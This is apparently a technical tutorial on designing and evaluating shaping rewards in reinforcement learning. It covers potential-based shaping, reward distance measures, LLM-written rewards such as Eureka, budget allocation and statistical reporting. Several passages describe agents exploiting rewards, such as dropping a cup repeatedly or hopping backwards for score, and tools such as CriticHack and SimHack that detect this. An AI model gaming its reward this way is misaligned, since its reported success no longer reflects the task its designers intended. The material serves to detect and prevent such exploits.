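Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup in a sink. In state A the arm is away from the cup, in B its hand is at the cup, in C it is holding the cup, and in D the cup is in the sink and the episode ends. The designer gives these shaping rewards:

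| Step | F |
|---|---|
| A to B: reach for the cup | 1 |
| B to A: move away | −1 |
| B to C: grasp the cup | 2 |
| C to B: put the cup down | −2 |
| C to A: drop the cup and move away | −1 |
| C to D: put the cup in the sink | 3 |

The rewards for reaching and moving away add up to zero, as do those for grasping and putting down. But the rewards in the loop A, B, C, A add up to 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, so the arm can earn unlimited reward by repeatedly picking up the cup and dropping it. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, finds such loops if the program reverses the signs of the rewards. For 1,000 states with four actions each, it needs about 4 million simple operations.

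The search is also worth running on R + F. If R also subtracted 1 for every step, each lap would total −1 without discounting, so repeating the loop would no longer increase the return.

Changing the reward for dropping the cup to −3 makes every loop add up to zero. When γ = 1, this means that a potential exists for all states the agent can return from. To construct it, set Φ(A) = 0 and let the potential of any other state be the total F along a route from A. Two routes to the same state must have the same total, because each forms a loop when combined with the same route back to A, and both loops add up to zero. Extending a route from s to s′ adds F to its total, so

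Φ(s′) = Φ(s) + F, or F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 0 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. In physics, the same reasoning shows that a force that does no work around any closed loop has a potential energy. Jenner and colleagues formalise this connection by treating potential-based shaping as a gradient.

No loop passes through a terminal state, so the designer has to check the endings separately. The values of F along every route from A to the sink add up to 6. Subtracting 6 from all the potentials leaves F unchanged and gives the sink its required potential of 0, while the other potentials become −6, −5 and −3. If the episode could also end with a broken cup, the values of F along every route from A to that ending would have to add up to 6 too.

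When rewards are discounted, their sum over any loop repeated forever from a state s must instead be −Φ(s), so every loop from s must give the same sum. At γ = 0.9, repeating A, B, A gives 0.53 and repeating A, B, C, A gives 1.37, so the corrected rewards are not potential-based at this discount factor.

### Solving a small copy of the task

A shaping reward that is not potential-based may still be harmless, and solving a small copy of the task shows whether it is harmless in that copy. Value iteration solves the copy by repeatedly recalculating the value of every action in every state from the current values of the next states, until the values stop changing. It needs the transition probabilities but no exploration, so a bad result cannot be due to poor learning.

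The designer solves the copy once with R and once with R + F. In the cup example, let R be 1 for putting the cup in the sink, with γ = 0.9. While the arm is holding the cup, its three actions have these values:

| Action | R | R + original F | R + corrected F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cup in the sink | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Put the cup down | 0.81 | 4.34 | 3.04 |
| Drop the cup and move away | 0.73 | 5.61 | 2.44 |

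With the original F, the optimal policy drops the cup every time and gets no reward from R. With the corrected F, the optimal policy puts the cup in the sink, even though this F fails the discounted loop test.

Two optimal policies may choose different but equally good actions, so comparing their returns under R is safer than comparing their actions. The check should also use several versions of the copy with different layouts, because a reward can pass in one layout and fail in another, as happened when Booth and colleagues checked practitioners' rewards this way.

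### Distances between reward functions

Two rewards can have the same optimal policy in one environment and different ones in another. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example on a three-by-three grid. If moves always succeed, the same route is optimal under both rewards. If the agent can slip, a detour is optimal under one of them because it loses 1 but avoids the risk of losing 4. The paper's method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares the reward functions directly and gives this pair a distance of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

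EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently from the same distribution, and A is a random action. To see the effect on shaping, put F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in place of R and write m for the average potential. The four terms become

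[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + [γ²m − γΦ(s′)] − [γm − Φ(s)] − [γ²m − γm] = 0

The standard form of F is therefore zero, so R and R + F have the same standard form. EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the standard forms of two rewards over a sample of transitions:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Correlation does not depend on scale, so doubling a reward does not change the distance either. Identical standard forms have a distance of 0, and exactly opposite ones have a distance of 1.

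EPIC can test the code for a shaping reward F that is meant to be potential-based. The distance between the original reward R and R + F should be close to zero, and a larger value may indicate a missing discount factor or a wrong sign. However, the theory assumes that episodes never end. If a terminal state has a non-zero potential and the code applies the same formula to every transition, EPIC still gives a distance of 0, even though that potential can change the optimal policy.

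Gleave and colleagues tested whether distance predicts the results of training in a maze. Agents trained on two learned rewards, at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward, had average returns of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on two other learned rewards, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, had average returns of −27 and −31.

The result depends on which transitions are in the sample. One reward matched the true reward except at a distant spot, where it was higher than at the goal. With transitions from a random policy, its distance from the true reward was only 0.017. Adding transitions from an expert raised the distance to 0.397, because the mixture of policies got past the wall more often. Agents trained on this reward had an average return of −30.

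EPIC's averages also include impossible transitions between unrelated states. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate for transitions unlike its training data. Its alternative, DARD, uses the environment's own transitions when it removes shaping.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove one more difference that cannot affect how policies rank in a given environment. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both cases has the same expected value as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. One version of their method chooses any fixed policy π, such as moving at random, and replaces each reward with the average of

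R + γV(s′) − V(s)

over the possible next states, where V is the value of π under R. Adding potential-based shaping lowers V by Φ, which exactly cancels the added reward. The method then rescales both rewards to the same size and measures how far apart they are.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from using the wrong reward to choose between policies, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. EPIC gives only an upper bound, relative to the size of the reward. In 49,152 comparisons on small random tasks, the correlation between distance and loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

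Estimates of the distance between two rewards can have large errors when they are made from samples. In a simulated arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a potential-shaped copy. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a false second target and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward, so the order was still correct. A designer could use such estimates to rank candidate rewards but not to decide whether one is safe.

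None of these distances measures learning speed. In the corridor, shaping R with a potential that rises towards the goal gives a reward at distance 0 from R, and so does shaping it with one that falls towards the goal. With initial estimates of zero, the rising potential guides the agent to the goal, while the falling one leads it away.

### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

A distance is of little use if nobody can write down the task reward. People can often still say which of two episodes is better, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well a reward agrees with those judgements. It counts pairs of episodes:

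coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties, so it also runs from −1 to 1.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, which introduced the coefficient, illustrates it with a car. Arriving returns 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of arriving and a 10 percent chance of crashing has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above parking under this reward, while a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of these four options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Lowering the crash return below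 −90 would raise the coefficient to 1. If crashing returned 0, the same as parking, there would be four agreements, one disagreement and one tie, giving 3 / √(6 × 5) = 0.55.

Potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient if the episodes in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. Otherwise, it can reverse a ranking. In the corridor, the return for walking to the goal is 1 from square 9 and 0.387 from square 0. Shaping with a potential equal to the square number divided by 10 changes these returns to 0.1 and 0.387.

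*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient because training policies in its environments takes a lot of resources. The paper lists as an advantage that the coefficient covers all the sampled episodes, not just those with the highest returns. But an agent is trained to maximize return, so one badly ranked episode can matter more than all the others. Suppose a person's ranking of 20 episodes matches the reward's ranking except for one exploit, which is last in the person's ranking and first in the reward's. The rankings agree on 171 pairs and disagree on 19, so the coefficient is still 0.80. If the exploit is missing from the sample, the coefficient is 1.

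### Two studies of the coefficient

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for the Hungry Thirsty grid. The researchers ranked 12 episodes by the true measure of performance and let participants see the ranking. Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93 percent with the coefficient, and 95 percent with the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. Each participant tried all three conditions, which makes the comparison more reliable than one between separate small groups. Participants also took about half as long with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the times did not include ranking the episodes.

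*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du et al., 2026) studied the harder task of tuning a reward. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad between two flags. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips, which clip an expert preferred in each pair, and the returns that their current weights gave to both clips. Six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each person's final reward with five seeds and measured how often the agents landed on the pad.

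The average success rate was 0.63 (standard error 0.18) with the coefficient and 0.20 (standard error 0.20) without it. The difference of 0.43 has a standard error of about 0.27, so a rough 95 percent interval runs from −0.10 to 0.96. The paper reports p = 0.042, which appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.08.

Because success rates cannot exceed 1, the figures for the five people without the coefficient mean that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. If one more person's reward had worked, the group's average would have doubled to 0.40. The result is promising, particularly alongside the 2025 study, but it gives little idea of how large the benefit is.

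Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so it did not save much work. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. In Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, these models did as well as or better than models trained with the usual method.

### Testing a reward on the starting policy

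The most resource-intensive checks before training run the starting policy and score what it does. *CriticHack* (2026) describes one for robots whose rewards come from a model that judges video. A robot may handle the wrong object and still get a high score. The check collects one batch of 120 to 512 attempts from the starting policy, compared with 5,040 attempts for a single training run. It flags the reward if attempts with the wrong object score higher on average than the attempts they could replace. The paper reports nine studies using the check, with seven of the nine predictions made before training. On a real robot, a person can label the videos from this batch by hand.

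A single pass cannot reveal an exploit that the starting policy never performs. *SimHack* (2026) instead simulates how behaviour will change during training and predicts the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts exploit the reward. It uses these predictions to order the training material and to find the prompts that contribute most to exploitation. In later training runs, both approaches delayed exploitation and improved performance on the intended task.

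## Comparing candidate rewards by training runs

Checks before training can rule out a faulty reward, but they cannot measure how quickly an agent learns from a sound one. For that, the designer has to train agents and compare them. The basic loop has four steps:

1. Propose several candidate rewards.
2. Train a policy on each, with the same algorithm and the same amount of training.
3. Score every policy on the task reward R.
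4. Keep the best candidate, or revise it and start again.

Step 3 has to use R because each candidate has its own scale. Multiplying a candidate by 100 multiplies its agent's return by 100 without making the agent better. Within a single run, though, the designer can use the return on the candidate's own reward to help choose between saved versions of the policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices for this loop, and saving the version with the highest return on that reward was one of only four that clearly helped.

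### Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used a language model, GPT-4, to propose and revise rewards. The model reads a description of the task and the environment's source code, with any existing reward removed, and writes 16 reward functions in Python. Eureka trains a PPO agent on each and keeps the function whose agent scores highest on the task. GPT-4 then receives that function and a log of how the task score and each reward term changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions. Each search lasts five rounds, and Eureka ran five searches per task, so it trained up to 400 agents for each task.

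Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Nine tasks came with the IsaacGym simulator, and the other 20 required two robot hands to work together, for example to pass an object from one to the other. They compared Eureka's rewards with those that the benchmarks' developers had written by hand, and report that Eureka did better on 83 percent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 percent. The 83 percent seems to include ties, since Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on 24 of the 29 tasks (all nine from IsaacGym and 15 of the others).

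For the IsaacGym tasks, the normalised score is

(Eureka − task measure alone) / |human − task measure alone|

where each name stands for the score of agents trained on that reward. If training on the task measure alone scores 2, the human reward 4 and Eureka 5, the normalised score is 1.5. When the human reward barely improves on the task measure, the divisor is small, and a modest difference looks very large.

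The PPO settings favoured the human rewards, because the benchmarks' developers had tuned them for those rewards. Eureka had the advantage of choosing among hundreds of candidates using the same measure that decided the comparison. The final scores came from five new training runs per reward, so a lucky run during the search could not raise them. Each new run was scored by the best of its 10 checkpoints, which favours rewards that produce agents with fluctuating performance. If ten checkpoints varied independently around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the best would average 0.65. In real training, neighbouring checkpoints perform similarly, so the effect is probably smaller.

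Both the log and the revisions helped. Giving GPT-4 only the task score, without the separate reward terms, lowered the average score on the IsaacGym tasks by 28.6 percent. Writing 32 first attempts also worked less well than writing 16 first attempts and then 16 revisions.

Eureka's rewards replace R during training, so the theorems about potentials do not apply to them. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* points out that someone also has to supply the task measure, because Eureka cannot determine what good performance is. Ma and colleagues tried a version in which a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to change. A large majority of 20 people preferred the resulting run, although it was slightly slower.

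### Successors and repeats

Later papers often use Eureka as a baseline, but with different language models and amounts of search. *RF-Agent* (2026) reran it on both original groups of tasks with cheaper models. *RDA* (2026) used GPT-5 and gave Eureka the same training budget as its own method, in which the model also receives images of the trained agent. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) ran Eureka with GPT-6 Astra but only two rounds of two candidates. That version trained four agents, compared with up to 400 in the original, so beating it is only weak evidence that a method is better than the full search.

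*MLREF* (2026) keeps Eureka's original 80 candidates per search. For its own method, it runs three complete searches, selects the best reward and retrains on it with five independent seeds. Retraining prevents a lucky run from inflating the final score. But if the competing methods had only one search each, part of any lead could come from the two extra searches.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives a more even comparison of six published methods on up to 21 tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. All but one of the methods trained 40 agents per search. REvolve, which evolves several groups of candidates instead of revising a single winner, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. The other methods, including Eureka, were hard to tell apart.

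Over five rounds of revision on the Meta-World tasks, the average EPIC distance between the candidate rewards and those supplied with the benchmark rose slightly. This distance had almost no correlation with how well the agents performed, so a designer shouldn't reject a candidate just because it differs from an expert's reward.

The loop also exposed a fault in the score on two humanoid tasks. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written controllers earned about as much by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place. More searching cannot fix this, because the search counts such behaviour as success.

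In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, write shaping rewards for grid tasks and then revise them after short trial runs. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over ten seeds.

| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 by 8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
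| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents without shaping had the highest average. One failed reward for DoorKey gave 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles and reached the goal in about 5 percent of episodes. Other rewards failed because the model used the environment's action codes incorrectly.

### Why the winner's score is too high

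Suppose 16 candidate rewards all have a true success rate of 0.50, and single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the designer trains one agent on each reward, the best run will average about 0.68, because the largest of 16 normally distributed values is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The extra 0.18 is due to chance. With 400 candidates, the best run would average about 0.80.

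Training five seeds per reward reduces the standard deviation of each average to 0.045, and the best average to about 0.58. Some bias remains because the designer still picks the highest of 16 noisy averages. Training the selected reward again with fresh seeds removes this bias, and those runs average 0.50. The designer should report only the fresh runs, because pooling them with the five used for selection would give about 0.54.

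For a fixed number of training runs, more seeds per candidate also means fewer candidates. The next table compares two ways to divide 80 runs when the rewards do differ. Their true success rates average 0.50, and the first column gives the standard deviation of those rates. Single runs again vary by 0.10.

| Spread of true rates | Candidates × seeds | Winner's score in the search | Winner's true rate |
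|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 80 × 1 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 16 × 5 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 80 × 1 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 16 × 5 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

One seed per reward is enough to find a good one when the rewards differ a lot, but the winner's score is far too high an estimate of its average performance. Extra seeds lead to a better choice when the differences are small.

A small pilot can show how much results vary with the reward and how much with the seed. Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five rewards and five seeds. On DoorKey, the reward accounted for an estimated 96 percent of the variance in success. On Hopper, it accounted for about 7 percent and the seed for 30 percent, with the rest due to interactions and other noise. The Hopper estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest using more of the budget for seeds on that task.

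Near-identical candidate rewards also waste training runs. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) found that a single batch from Eureka could contain rewards that differed only in wording, such as a variable name. Each copy gives the same idea another chance to score well by luck.

### Dividing a training budget with ORSO

Training every candidate to the end spends most of the budget on rewards that the designer will discard. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ORSO*, divide training into short turns and decide after each turn which candidate to train next:

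1. A language model writes K rewards, and the program creates an untrained policy for each.
2. A selection rule picks one reward.
3. PPO trains that reward's policy for one turn, which is a hundredth of a normal training run.
4. The program scores the policy on the task reward and updates its records.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the budget runs out. The program returns the policy with the best task score and the reward that produced it.

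The selection rule that worked best on average, D³RB, comes from earlier work by Dann and colleagues. It gives each candidate an allowance of d√n for falling short of the best policy, where n is the number of turns the candidate has had. All candidates start with the same small d, and the one with the smallest allowance gets the next turn. If a candidate's average score trails the leader's by more than its allowance and random noise can explain, the rule doubles its d. Because the rule keeps d√n roughly equal across candidates, doubling a candidate's d reduces its long-run share of turns to a quarter of what it would have been.

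For example, a budget of 10 full runs of 100 turns each gives 1,000 turns, enough to train only 10 of 16 candidates to the end. If D³RB soon doubles d twice for 15 of them and never for the best, the best gets about 516 turns, or five full runs, and each of the others gets about 32, or a third of a run.

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six simulated robot tasks, with budgets of 5, 10 and 15 full training runs and 4, 8 or 16 candidates at a time. At the largest budget, its average task score was 56 percent higher than the score from training each candidate to the end. With a budget of 10 or more runs, ORSO also exceeded the average score of the human-written rewards. On one GPU, it reached that human score about as fast as training candidates in parallel on up to eight GPUs, although these times are estimates based on how long one PPO update takes.

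Simpler rules, such as usually training the current leader and occasionally a random candidate, also did much better than training every candidate to the end. The choice of rule mattered more when one task had 48 or 96 candidates. In that task, D³RB consistently found a good reward, while the greedier rules depended more on luck.

ORSO's theory guarantees a result comparable to training on the best reward from the start, provided that the best reward's cumulative score is never behind any other's. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover cases where the best reward starts slowly and overtakes the others later.

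### When early results mislead

Suppose an agent trained with reward A scores 0.40 after a tenth of the training and then levels off at 0.50, while an agent trained with reward B scores only 0.10 at that point but eventually reaches 0.90. A designer who drops the lower-scoring reward after a tenth of the training would discard B, even though it leads to the higher final score.

A bad reward can also look good early in training. In the corridor with a goal reward of 2, the agent learned to finish before it learned that circling earned more reward.

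Wang and colleagues varied the length of the trial runs that guided their revisions, with three seeds per setting. On KeyCorridor, final success was 49 percent with trials of 300 episodes, 40 percent with 500 and 100 percent with 800. On DoorKey, the same lengths gave 67, 100 and 98 percent. Three seeds are too few to read much into the smaller differences, but using 300 episodes was clearly risky on both tasks.

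Automatic warnings based on early results can do harm too. One of Wang and colleagues' rules flagged a reward as exploited if the return was high and the success rate low. Their running and hopping tasks have no success signal, so the recorded success rate was always zero and the warning appeared in every round. The language model responded by removing useful reward terms.

A designer can test how well early scores predict final ones by training four to six varied candidates to the end. If their ranking a quarter of the way through training matches the final ranking, the designer can reasonably drop weak candidates at that point. If the ranking keeps changing, candidates need longer trials.

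### Finding out what caused a gain

A shaped agent can beat an unshaped one for reasons unrelated to the shaping, such as more training. On Hopper, agents trained with Wang and colleagues' revised rewards reached a return of 525, compared with 453 for unshaped agents. But revising the rewards had used 600 extra episodes for trials, and unshaped agents given the same number of extra episodes reached 882. On DoorKey, extra training raised unshaped agents' success only from 2.3 to 4.7 percent, so it cannot explain the shaped agents' gain there.

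Bahrpeyma proposes a set of comparisons as a standard for future studies of shaping rewards that change during training, but has not checked how many published studies meet it.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Training on R alone | Does shaping help at all? |
| The best available fixed potential | Does the shaping reward need to change during training? |
| The same method with adaptation frozen | Do the updates add anything to the guidance? |
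| Every method with a similar tuning budget | Did one method win because someone tuned it more? |
| Deliberately misleading shaping | What happens if the designer's guidance is wrong? |

Suppose the success rate is 0.30 with R alone, 0.55 with the best fixed potential, 0.58 with adaptation frozen and 0.60 with the full method. Adaptation adds 0.02, the difference between the full method and the frozen version. If a paper reported only the first and last figures, readers might credit adaptation with the whole gain of 0.30.

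The designer has to say when the shaping reward is frozen. Freezing it in its initial form tests whether the updates improve it. Training a new agent from the start on the final form tests whether the reward has to change during training or the method found a good fixed reward.

Tuning one method more than another can make it look better when it isn't. If two methods both have a true score of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of 20 settings for one will average 0.69, while a single setting for the other will average 0.50. Tuning includes the language model's instructions. In Wang and colleagues' main DoorKey results, revision seemed to add 39 points to the first attempt. When both versions got the same detailed instructions, the first attempt reached 79.2 percent and the revised one 94.6 percent, with a 95 percent interval for the difference of −5.5 to 43.8 points. A simple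 search with the same number of model calls and episodes reached 98.4 percent.

To test misleading guidance, the designer can reverse its sign, as Hu and colleagues did on Cart Pole. This shows how much a mistaken belief about the task would hurt performance and whether the method recovers from it.

### How certain a difference is

An average over a few seeds should be reported with a confidence interval. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small sets of these runs to see how much the results varied. Using the median score across games, they needed about 25 runs to reliably detect a 25 percent improvement and about 100 to detect a 10 percent improvement, whereas most studies used 3 to 10.

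"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends a bootstrap interval for the overall score. For each task, a program randomly draws as many runs as the task has, with replacement, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the overall score. After thousands of repetitions of both steps, the middle 95 percent of the scores form the interval. To compare two rewards, the designer should calculate the interval for their difference in score, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. With only three runs per task, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow.

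Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It varies less than the median, but it can hide occasional failures. If a shaping reward gives a score of 0.90 in eight runs and 0 in two, the interquartile mean is 0.90 and the ordinary mean is 0.72. A designer who cares about reliability should therefore report the score of every run.

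The scoring rule must also be the same for both rewards. A published comparison favoured the algorithm CURL over DER, but CURL's scores came from a rule based on maximum scores. When Agarwal and colleagues rescored DER with that kind of rule, its scores rose far above those published for CURL.

For a single task, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap by default, but recommends Student's t when the scores fit its assumptions, because Student's t then needs fewer runs. Suppose the mean scores for two rewards differ by 0.08, with five seeds per reward and a standard deviation of 0.10. The t interval for the difference runs from −0.07 to 0.23, so either reward could be better. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 on each side of the difference would take about 32 seeds per reward.

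Testing many rewards or tasks makes false findings likely. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one 95 percent interval excludes zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for the number of comparisons. In one of six tests by Wang and colleagues, revision with Claude Opus 5 added 15.7 points on KeyCorridor (bootstrap interval 3.7 to 29.4), but only four of the ten pairs of runs differed, and the corrected p-value was 0.75.

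### A procedure for choosing a shaping reward

The following procedure uses 60 full training runs as an example. The proportions are a starting point, and a pilot may justify changing them.

1. **Fix the target.** Write down R, the training length and the smallest gain that would be worth having. Decide which behaviours R fails to measure, and plan to watch videos for them.
2. **Train on R alone with five seeds.** If the agent already succeeds reliably and fast enough, stop here and use no shaping.
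3. **Prepare up to 16 candidates.** Include at least one simple potential. Remove near-copies and any reward that fails the checks that need no training.
4. **Train one agent on each candidate (16 runs).** If early scores have proved informative, use short turns and move the saved training to the leaders. Score everything on R.
5. **Train the best three with five new seeds each (15 runs).** Choose between them on these runs alone, and reject any whose agents behave badly in the videos.
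6. **Confirm the winner (24 runs).** Train eight fresh seeds each on the winner, on R alone and on the best simple fixed reward, after similar tuning. The earlier runs on R alone don't count here. The designer continued only because they went badly, so they may understate what R can do.
7. **Calculate the interval for the winner's gain over R alone.** With a standard deviation of 0.10 and eight seeds each, it extends about 0.11 on either side. If the whole interval lies below the smallest useful gain, drop the shaping. If it includes both zero and a useful gain, run more seeds or use R alone, which cannot distort the task.
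8. **Test when to stop shaping.** Once the agent regularly earns task reward, copy it and continue some copies on R + F and others on R alone. If the copies on R alone do as well, drop F for the rest of training. If their success collapses, the agent still needs the guidance, as it did in Montezuma's Revenge when the novelty bonus faded.

If R falls across several seeds while R + F keeps rising, the designer should stop the run, go back to a checkpoint from before the fall and continue on R alone. With a fixed potential Φ, the agent's stored value estimates will be too low by Φ(s), so the code should add Φ(s) back to them. The designer should also remove F from any rewards in the replay buffer, or the agent will keep learning from it.
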